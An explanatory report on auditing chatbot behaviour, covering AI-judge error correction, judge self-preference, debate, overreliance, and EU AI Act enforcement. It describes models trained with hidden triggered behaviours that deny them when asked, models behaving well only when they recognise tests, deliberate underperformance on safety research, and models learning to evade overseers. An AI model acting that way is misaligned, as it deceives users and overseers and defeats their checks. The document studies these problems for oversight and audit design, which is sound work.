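A support group that loads its members' conversations into Docent no longer has to rely on OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT behaved, but it does have to trust the model that reads the transcripts. If that model flags a passage where ChatGPT seems to reinforce a delusion, a member can follow the link and check. If it finds the behaviour in 10% of the conversations, or in none, she can't check without reading many of them herself, so counts and clean results require much more trust than single examples.

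### Correcting a judge's count

An AI judge can miss a bad conversation or flag a harmless one. Its sensitivity is the share of bad conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it passes. Careful human graders decide which conversations are bad and which are harmless.

The share that a judge flags is rarely the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

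true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of 1,000 conversations. The true rate of harmful conversations is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. About 59 conversations were harmful, and the judge caught 53 of them. It also flagged 5% of the 941 harmless ones, or about 47, so nearly half of the flagged conversations were false alarms.

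The answer changes a great deal with the judge's specificity:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if the judge flags 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 10.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 5.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 7.7% |

When a behaviour is rare, almost all conversations are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. In the third row, false alarms alone would account for every flag.

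To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people must label some conversations themselves. If they label 100 harmless conversations and the judge passes 95, its specificity could plausibly be from about 0.91 to 0.99, and the true rate in the example from about 1% to 10%. With 1,000 harmless conversations, the range for the true rate narrows to roughly 4% to 7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected figures can become unstable when people have labelled only a few examples, and that checking the judge's quality can reveal a poor judge without fully repairing its results. This is because the bottom of the fraction in the formula approaches zero as sensitivity and specificity approach a total of 1, the point at which the judge does no better than guessing.

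The labelled sample can contain a larger share of bad conversations than the whole collection, as long as the judge is equally accurate on both. How people choose the sample still matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a human check of 100 replies its AI judge had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe. People agreed with 93% of the verdicts, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements the judge had called a reply safe that people considered unsafe.

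The judge caught 99 of the 112 unsafe replies in that sample, but this sensitivity of 88% depends on the researchers having filled half the sample with flagged replies. Suppose the same judge flagged only 10% of a large collection, and that, as in the sample, 99% of the flagged replies and 13% of the passed replies were unsafe. The true rate of unsafe replies would be 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13 = 21.6%, and the judge would have caught fewer than half of them.

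### How often judges agree with people

Most studies report how often a judge agrees with people, without separating its two kinds of error. This figure can be misleading. If 95% of conversations are harmless, a judge that passes everything will agree with people 95% of the time while missing every harmful one. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found, in a small pilot with 54 model responses, that for most kinds of label a judge agreed with the author about as often as it would have by always giving the most common answer. Many researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

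A useful comparison is how often two people agree on the same material. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) provides this comparison for undesirable behaviour by AI models, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) for whether agents stayed within their authority and safety limits, and *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) for whether a model sticks to a claim when a user disputes it.

| Study | Judge and person | Two people |
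|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) | 88.9% (kappa 0.76) |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | kappa 0.52 | kappa 0.54 |

In each case the AI judge agreed with a person almost as often as a second person did. The undergraduates who graded delusional conversations for Kirgis and colleagues agreed more with the AI judge than with each other. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from vague rubrics and borderline cases, which a better judge can't fix. But a judge that matches human graders can still be wrong, because people and models can overlook the same thing.

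An AI judge tends to agree with humans more often when the question is simpler. In the study of disputed claims, the judge chose from four categories and matched the verdict of two agreeing humans 44.9% of the time. Agreement rose to 85.2% when the researchers reduced the categories to whether the model kept or dropped its claim.

Newer judges may do somewhat better. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched people's safety verdicts on 269 of 300 conversations, or 89.7%. But the human checkers looked again at the cases where they disagreed with the judge, which may have raised the figure.

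### Judges that favour their relatives

To rank several models, an AI judge needs a low error rate and must also make the same errors about each model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one.

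A model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one, so the researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average and by nearly three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked them highly, and its bias by this measure was only about one place.

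Hiding the models' names made almost no difference to the bias, which fell slightly when the researchers revealed them. Removing the marking criteria didn't reduce it either. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so Ansari and colleagues can show that the judges disagree in a predictable direction, but not which of them is right.

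AI judges favour answers from other models in their own family, as well as their own answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used older open-weight models in two sizes, so that no judge assessed its own work. Judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that most pairs of related models show such a preference across several languages, even after allowing for human verdicts. One likely reason is that models in the same family tend to predict each other's wording more easily. Awuni and colleagues found that accounting for this removed 61% of the statistical link between family and preference, though they don't claim that it causes the preference.

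They also found that the judge picked a different winner 55.4% of the time when they swapped the order of two answers. Testers can detect this by running every comparison in both orders, but a judge's preference for models from its own family is harder to remove. Suppose two chatbots each encourage delusions in 10% of conversations, and a judge catches 90% of one chatbot's cases but only 70% of its own relative's. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations, it will flag 13.5% of the first chatbot's conversations and 11.5% of its relative's, so its relative will look safer. Correcting both figures with the same 90% sensitivity would still leave the second too low, so people need to label conversations from each chatbot separately.

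Using AI judges from several companies also helps, especially if testers publish each judge's scores so readers can see whether the ranking depends on one judge. In Awuni and colleagues' study, changing which model families were on the panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

### Non-experts helped by debate

All these checks assume that people can recognise a bad reply when they read it, but often they can't, for instance when a chatbot gives advice about an unfamiliar medicine. In the 2022 "sandwiching" experiment, people got better answers with an unreliable chatbot's help. Researchers have since put more effort into debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. They hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

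In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the early results on debate as mixed. In studies from 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but didn't reliably help when everyone had the same information.

The researchers ran their own experiments with 507 people, using questions about little-known science and technology. They arranged the groups so that about half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A control group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

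That is a real gain, but people who had read a debate still did only a little better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. The debate group started ten points behind the control group and finished nine points ahead, so its final lead was smaller than its improvement.

Pooling people's answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups, giving confident members more weight, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer didn't improve accuracy further. When weaker AI models were the judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most of the other models didn't improve significantly without instructions that gave them a prior belief, and one small model got much worse.

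A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's cognitive biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In some debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to make them longer, fill them with jargon, include logical fallacies or fix attention on an early claim. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of people correctly identified which side's speeches had been manipulated, and they chose that side less often.

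The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. People were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so differences in difficulty between stories may explain part of that gap.

### More confident without being more accurate

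AI help can be worse than no help if it makes people stop doubting. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, using questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment with 812 people, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. People could decline to answer at any time, and in the first of the five experiments they did so 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time with it.

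Small payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones led people to consult the AI less and raised their accuracy with it available to 17%, still far below what people managed alone. Because the researchers picked questions the AI would fail, these experiments measure how readily people follow bad advice, not how often AI advice is bad.

An AI's explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's answers improved people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding its explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classifying news articles matched the reference labels 47% of the time on their own and about 50% with AI predictions and explanations. Their confidence rose whether or not the AI's prediction matched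 the reference label.

Relying on a single AI adviser may be especially risky. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people assess statements about Covid-19. Among people with mainstream views who began and ended with the wrong answer, confidence rose by 20.0% after they talked to one AI adviser, compared with 9.9% after a debate. People can also be misled without becoming more confident. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people generally accepted a deliberately deceptive assistant's answers about videos, and were about as confident as people who had no assistant.

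None of these experiments involved checking an AI model's behaviour, so the effects in an audit could be smaller or larger. But many of the auditors who used the HAAC agents accepted the software's verdicts with few changes, and presenting every verdict with a fluent explanation encourages this.

### Planting faults to test the tools

To measure whether an auditing tool finds hidden faults, researchers need models whose faults they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours. Some flattered users, some argued against regulating AI, and others had a secret loyalty to a country. The researchers then trained the models not to admit their behaviour when asked. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents confessed about 51% of the time without this extra training, and about 2%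 of the time with the more effective form of it.

An AI investigator examined each model with 13 sets of tools, 16 times with each set. It could make up to ten guesses per attempt, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. It succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and more than 50% of the time with the best tools, which is a modest rate given such generous scoring.

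The best tools used a second AI model to write a wide range of prompts, ran them all and gave the investigator the results. One model, for example, praised people's work excessively only if they appeared to work at Anthropic. The investigator saw nothing unusual in ordinary conversation with it. A tool then had the model write messages that its users might send, and in some of these the user claimed to work at Anthropic. When the investigator sent the messages back, the model gave the excessive praise.

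Tools for looking inside the models gave mixed results. The best of them raised the success rate for the models that opposed AI regulation from 0% to 88% in one training group, but its output was sometimes too vague to be useful. Outsiders who can't obtain a model's weights may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than they fear, at least when checking for faults like these.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator, by checking whether each tool's output contained the clue needed to find the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the investigator, which the researchers call the "tool-to-agent gap". The investigator might try a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation, follow a false lead, or see the hidden behaviour and dismiss it as incidental. There may be a similar gap between tools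 and people, but AuditBench hasn't measured it, because an AI agent did all the investigating. A designer of tools for non-experts could give the same models to volunteers and count how many planted faults they find.

Results with planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise by accident. How the researchers trained the models strongly affected how hard the behaviours were to find, and nobody knows which method best resembles ordinary training. Still, the results suggest that an audit that finds nothing proves little. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and an audit would find such a fault half the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden fault is still 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11%.

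### Models that recognise tests

The model that flattered Anthropic's staff behaved normally with everyone else. A model that can tell a test from real use could also behave well only during tests, even if nobody trained it to.

Developers and outside evaluators now treat models' ability to recognise tests as a practical problem. Meridian Labs built Dish to make tests harder to recognise, and Britain's AI Security Institute can scan transcripts for signs that a model recognised one. A scan can find cases where a model wrote that it suspected a test, but it can't rule out that a model suspected one and wrote nothing.

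Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5% of real conversations. It recognises 80% of test conversations as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but acts as usual in the rest, so the test will show a rate of 1%. Even a flawless judge won't reveal the difference, and the correction formula won't help, because the transcripts from the recognised tests really are harmless and don't represent how the chatbot behaves in real use.

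A model's ability to recognise tests mainly weakens conclusions drawn from good behaviour. A dangerous reply in a test still shows that the model can produce one, although a model that treats an unrealistic scenario as fiction may comply with a request it would refuse in real use. Test recognition also makes models harder to compare, because a new model that scores better than an old one may behave better, recognise more tests, or both.

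Saved conversations and user complaints don't have this weakness, because they come from real use. They miss rare faults and can't show, before a model is released, how it will behave, but they are a good way to check a reassuring test result. If a chatbot passes a test on delusions but its users keep sending in transcripts where it encourages delusions, testers should suspect the test.

### Whether specialised overseers can keep up

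Steinhardt accepts that people can't keep up with checking models unaided, since errors become harder to spot as models improve. He also thinks general-purpose chatbots are inadequate assistants, because by the time they are good enough at oversight, the models that need overseeing will be just as capable. He wants to train small, specialised assistants that could surpass people at oversight without being especially capable at anything else.

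He argues that because AI systems produce huge numbers of transcripts and neuron activations, developers could use automatic scoring to train such assistants on a very large scale. His main example is Transluce's neuron describer, which started as a version of Llama with 8 billion weights. It outperformed GPT-4, which was probably at least ten times larger.

That example shows that a small specialist can beat a large generalist at describing neurons. It is weaker evidence about judging behaviour, because the researchers could check the neuron descriptions against real activations but had to rely on an AI judge to score a search for harmful advice. An investigator agent that is rewarded whenever the judge flags a reply is also rewarded when the judge flags a harmless one. After thousands of attempts, the agent may have become good at finding replies that the judge gets wrong. The judge's specificity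 on ordinary transcripts then no longer applies, and people have to read the flagged replies before anyone counts them as harmful.

Critics raise the harder problem that some faults are difficult to recognise even after a search has found them. Examples are a program that cheats in a way that fools expert programmers and a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research. Steinhardt hopes that assistants can break such problems into simpler parts that people or software can check. This could plausibly expose a hidden shortcut in a program, but it is harder to see how it would reveal whether a model was trying its best.

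Developers could also make a good overseer unreliable by training models against it. A model that is penalized whenever the overseer catches it misbehaving may learn to misbehave in ways the overseer misses. Using the overseer only for audits gives the model fewer chances to learn this, but then developers can't use it to correct the model during training. Outside auditors are well placed to keep some of their tests out of training, provided they don't share all of them with the developer.

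Steinhardt's proposed measure of success suits tools for the public well. After someone has used an assistant, researchers would ask her probing questions about the model and check her answers. This would expose a tool that left its users confident but mistaken. The debate and advice experiments measured something similar, but their questions were about science, films and detective stories, not the behaviour of a model the person had just audited.

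### Keeping people in the judging

People can be useful even if they judge only some of the cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ways to divide fact-checking between people and AI, using 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. People working alone correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 75.1% of the time, and an AI that could search the web did so 87.7% of the time.

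The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and treated the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, they replaced the AI's verdicts with a majority vote of several people. The vote was correct on 71.3% of these sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI, and the replacement raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Giving people search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, worked best and raised it further, to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict, they relied on it too much. A transcript tool could likewise show the relevant passages first and reveal the AI's verdict only after the user had given her own.

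This arrangement depends on the AI's confidence being a reliable guide to its accuracy. The figures imply that it was also wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences on which the researchers kept its verdict. An auditor should therefore have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts too, which would also supply labels for estimating sensitivity and specificity. Careful raters can establish whether a sentence is accurate, but people may disagree about whether a reply flatters someone too much, even when they have all the evidence.

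Judging by the debate experiments, collecting several people's votes separately works better for difficult cases than asking a group to reach agreement. Liu and colleagues suggest having people assess the evidence and logic before they choose a side, perhaps with a checklist. They haven't tested this, but people in their study who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other explanations.

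Any AI assistance given to raters needs retesting as they gain experience. Jain and colleagues found that once their raters had practised, even the search results and quotations stopped helping, and seeing the AI's verdicts made the raters less accurate.

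## Making results readable to the public and to regulators

Readers can draw unsupported conclusions from a correct audit figure. Suppose careful graders and a well-tested AI judge agree that a chatbot reinforced delusions in 10% of an audit's conversations. A newspaper reader may conclude that the chatbot does this in 10% of all its conversations, or that a rival that scored 5% in a different audit is twice as safe.

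### Why a correct score can mislead

A score applies to one version of a model, accessed by one route and tested with particular settings, prompts and cases. The delusion studies showed how much the version and the route can matter. Settings, such as the number of attempts the model gets, can matter as much. *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' testing by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, mentions "pass@5" results in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 is the share of tasks that a model completes at least once in five attempts. If a model succeeds on 20% of single attempts and each attempt is independent, its pass@5 score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The pass@5 score matters more for an attacker who can keep trying and recognise a right answer, while the single-attempt rate matters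 more for someone who asks once and acts on the reply.

The choice of cases can even reverse a ranking. In this invented example, chatbot A handles mild cases well and severe cases badly, while chatbot B is more consistent:

| Cases in the test | A reinforces delusions | B reinforces delusions |
|---|---|---|
| Mild only | 2% | 6% |
| Severe only | 30% | 20% |
| 80% mild, 20% severe | 7.6% | 8.8% |
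| Half mild, half severe | 16% | 13% |

A tester who used mostly mild cases would recommend A, and one who used equal numbers of mild and severe cases would recommend B, even though both measured correctly. A reader choosing a chatbot for a brother with severe delusions needs the results for severe cases in the second row, so testers should publish results for each kind of case alongside any average.

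### From a test rate to real conversations

To estimate how often a fault occurs in ordinary use, a tester has to multiply the test rate by the share of real conversations that resemble the test. If the chatbot reinforces delusions in 10% of simulated crisis conversations, and one real conversation in 1,000 resembles those, then:

0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or 100 conversations per million

How often a model shows a behavior in real use depends on how often it does so in a test and what share of real conversations resemble that test. Testers measure the test rate, but the share is usually unknown. If the test rate is 10% and one real conversation in 1,000 resembles the test, the estimate is 100 cases per million conversations. If the share were one in 200, the estimate would be 500, and if it were one in 10,000, it would be 10. An error of two percentage points in the test rate would change the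 original estimate only from 100 to 80 or 120, so running more simulated conversations would improve it very little. Developers could estimate the share from their own logs, and publishing it would help outsiders more than a more precise test result.

The calculation also assumes that real conversations are as difficult as the simulated ones. If a test is full of hard cases, as Transluce's was, the estimate will probably be too high.

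The figure of 100 per million also leaves out any failures the test didn't cover. If the chatbot reinforced a delusion in one in 5,000 of the other 999,000 conversations, that would add about 200 cases, twice as many as the crisis conversations produced.

A rate per conversation can also hide the risk to a particular person. One hundred in a million sounds tiny, but someone in a long crisis might have 20 conversations about it. If each carried an independent 10% risk of harm, the chance of at least one harmful conversation would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

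### What each format keeps and drops

Developers and auditors publish results in several formats, each of which drops some of this context:

| Format | What it usually keeps | What it usually drops |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer's account of its tests and safeguards | Most transcripts, and tests the developer chose not to report |
| Short label | A few facts in a fixed layout | Test conditions, uncertainty and unusual cases |
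| Leaderboard | An order and a score for each model | The reasons for a score and differences between users |
| Interactive report | Links from scores to methods and examples | Little, but readers have to decide what to open |

System cards are long partly because developers, regulators and researchers all read them, but they can still leave out what an outsider needs. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, and that rules on AI documentation are less clear and less strictly enforced than those in fields such as healthcare.

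Labels can describe an AI service without showing how its model behaves. AI Nutrition Facts, which borrows the layout of food labels, lists the type of model, how long the service keeps data and whether a person oversees it, among other details. None of these shows how often the model encourages a delusion. The European Commission has designed three voluntary icons to show whether AI was involved in making a piece of content. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald says that a label of this kind doesn't show whether the content is accurate, misleading or manipulative.

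A leaderboard is convenient for choosing between models, but a model's rank can hide a cause that matters to the choice, such as the unstated time limit in the Terminal-Bench case. With an interactive report such as Transluce's, readers can find the cause by opening the conversations behind a rate. However, they may remember a few shocking transcripts and forget the rate.

### Whether lay readers understand the documents

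The best experiment on this question is *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), which compared a one-page summary of an AI system's risks and benefits with a full report containing the same kinds of information. The participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public matched to the census by age, sex and race.

The documents described two hypothetical supermarket systems, one that recognised customers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. Each participant used the card for one system and the report for the other, then wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers marked the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. They gave high marks for specific, varied arguments and a clear recommendation.

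| Average mark out of 5 | With the report | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 |

Members of the public who used the card wrote better emails than experts who used the report. Members of the public took an average of 5 minutes 26 seconds with the card, about a minute less than with the report. They rated the card's usability at 63 out of 100 and the report's at 49, and 70% preferred the card.

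The marks don't directly measure understanding, though. The marking scheme rewarded emails that covered risks, data, benefits and safeguards, and the card was organised under similar headings, so a participant could have gained marks by following its headings. A convincing email might also be based on a misreading. Factual questions about the documents, including what they did not establish, would have tested comprehension better.

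Questions about what a result leaves unspecified matter because readers fill gaps with their own assumptions. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested people on explanations of machine-learning models. With two types of chart, people were more likely to understand what the chart showed but less likely to notice what it left unspecified. Someone who correctly reads "10%" in a report might likewise assume it means 10% of all conversations, even if the report doesn't say so.

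Bogucka and colleagues cite an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found longer model cards (summaries of a model's uses, performance and limitations) harder to understand, but the short version slightly reduced their trust in the AI. Lower trust could be a drawback for a company, but it may be sensible for readers to be more cautious when they have seen only a summary.

In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), every specialist doubted that an analyst without machine-learning expertise would understand a standard model card or know what to do with it. The interviews are evidence only of what specialists expect, and they predate today's system cards.

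None of these studies tested whether the public can understand a system card for a current chatbot, and there is little published evidence on that question. A useful experiment would show people the same test result in four formats (a system card, a label, a ranking and an interactive report) and ask how often the fault found in the test happens in ordinary use. In all four formats, the correct answer would be that the test doesn't show this.

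Research on communicating risk offers some guidance on presenting results. Bogucka and colleagues cite evidence that readers who struggle with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". An auditor could therefore write: "In a test with difficult simulated crises, the chatbot reinforced delusions in about 10 of every 100 conversations. We don't know how common such conversations are."

### Who reads on the public's behalf

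Even clearly written documents take time that people may not have. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Challenges of Implementing AI With “Democratic Values”*, compares publishing technical details of AI systems to giving passengers an aircraft's blueprints and expecting them to decide whether it is safe to fly. Unless someone else can interpret the documents, disclosure shifts the work of finding harm onto people who are already overburdened.

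In *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, Meehan (2023) argues that people often don't know what information they want, and that companies can bury important details in documents few people read. Disclosure rules can even help large companies, which can afford to comply with them and to lobby over what they require. A chatbot developer could publish a 300-page system card and then argue that users had accepted the risks it described.

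The usual reply is that most citizens don't need to read such documents, because journalists, unions and charities can do it for them. Verma and colleagues cite ProPublica, an American newsroom that examined software used to predict whether defendants would reoffend and reported bias against defendants of colour. Readers didn't have to repeat the analysis. Ride-hailing drivers similarly used FairFare's pooled pay figures to organise without each studying everyone's payslips.

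American freedom-of-information law partly relies on journalists and public-interest groups to obtain records on the public's behalf. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* quotes a description of the 1966 law as "designed by journalists, for journalists". Public-interest groups have since used it to obtain a computer model behind the government's greenhouse-gas policy. But commercial businesses now make the overwhelming majority of requests, so the law mostly serves those who can profit from it. It also leaves private companies' records largely out of reach, even when the companies do government work. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, people could request NASA's records but not those of the private contractor mainly responsible for the shuttle.

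An Idaho law goes further in criminal justice by opening data and records about some algorithms to public inspection and testing, but O'Shaughnessy found few signs that local civil-society groups had the resources to use it. This is a serious problem for the argument that intermediaries can relieve individuals of the work, because someone has to pay them to do it. Intermediaries are also the kind of specialist that Pamuk worries the public will come to depend on, although readers can at least compare several newspapers and charities.

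Both critics accept that disclosure is useful and want public money to support it. O'Shaughnessy would strengthen consumer-protection agencies, civil-rights offices and local media. Meehan wants a funded agency that uses independent auditors and can impose fines. Meehan also wants researchers to find out what the public wants to know before lawmakers decide what companies must publish.

### What a regulator needs from a test

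An evaluation measures how often a model behaves a certain way under stated conditions, which may not show whether a company met a legal duty. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks, and extra duties on providers of the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply.

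Some of these duties concern the company's conduct. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the Code must have independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk. They are exempt if a model is already proven comparably safe or if they cannot find suitable evaluators after "reasonable efforts". Emails and contracts would show whether a company made those efforts, but a model's score would not, since the company could meet or breach the duty regardless of how its model behaves.

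To decide whether a risk is too high, a regulator needs a threshold. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a percentage of delusional conversations above which a model breaks the law. The Act's extra duties cover risks of large-scale harm. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* includes cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation among its examples of such risks. It does not include delusions, so a regulator would first have to show that reinforcing them at scale counts as a risk of this kind.

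Suppose it did so and set the limit at 9% on a specified test. The regulator would then need an error range. A model that reinforced delusions in 65 of 650 independent conversations would have a measured rate of 10%, but its true rate on that test could plausibly be from about 8% to 12%. If the 650 conversations came from only 157 simulated users, they wouldn't be fully independent. In the extreme case where every conversation with the same user had the same result, the range would widen to roughly 5% to 15%.

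The regulator also has to decide who bears the risk from this uncertainty. It could act only when the whole range lies above 9%, which protects companies from an unlucky test but leaves some harmful models in use. Or it could require the whole range to lie below 9%, which would mean a measured rate of about 7% or less in 650 independent conversations. The second rule includes a safety margin, and METR (2025) lists "appropriate safety margins" among the features of evaluations in a model framework based on the Code.

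Next, the regulator needs evidence that the test measures the right thing. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects testing practices that may promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For the delusion test, internal validity means the score reflects the chatbot's behaviour and not a fault in the test, such as a biased judge. External validity means the result holds for real users. Reproducibility means another team following the same instructions would get a similar result.

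The right test depends on the duty. The Code calls for companies to use methods strong enough to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, matched to what attackers could do and how people will use the model. It also gives external evaluators access to versions with the fewest safety measures. Testing these versions is a sensible way to find out what an attacker might achieve, but a high score for dangerous abilities doesn't show that the public's chatbot behaves badly. A regulator investigating harm to ordinary users would also have to test the app they use.

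Finally, the evidence has to be about a fixed version of the product. A finding about ChatGPT-5 in August 2025 would have been badly out of date by October. An investigator therefore needs to know the exact model, the app's hidden instructions, the settings and the date, and somebody has to keep that version available for retesting. Otherwise the company can answer every finding by saying that the product has changed. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle whether the company broke the law earlier.

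### The Commission's powers and staff

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines accountability as the ability of some forum to request information, discuss it and impose a sanction. The Commission has had all three powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how they escalate:

1. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information.
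2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or if its panel of scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require a company to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can also make a company's own promises legally binding.

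Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Another regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, covers how companies must provide access and how the Commission selects experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

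The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission did not publicly name the recipients of the first set, so journalists and charities could not easily follow up.

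By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. These questions should produce useful facts, but the Commission still has to rely on the companies' answers. Uuk also summarises an open letter complaining that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing use.

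Supervising AI models takes staff. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 people, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission had proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office, but part-time advisers can't replace permanent staff who follow an investigation from beginning to end.

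The Commission's AI Office has few staff, which makes it more important that outsiders send evidence it can use. The Commission has opened online tools for complaints and whistleblowers. A support group for relatives of users who developed delusions could submit a complaint, but if it sent only disturbing transcripts, officials would have to work out which duty the company might have broken. The group would do better to include the model version, dates and method, and to identify the relevant provision, which would require reading the law.

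### Making the rules themselves readable

*AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a website meant to help people read AI laws and policies. Its collection has 3,653 versions of laws, bills and policies, about 278,000 pages in all, from city, state and national governments. Users can search for a document or upload one, then ask an AI assistant about it in ordinary language. The answers include numbered citations that open the relevant passage. Users can also request an analysis from a particular viewpoint, such as a policymaker's or an ordinary civilian's, or draft an amendment and publish it for discussion.

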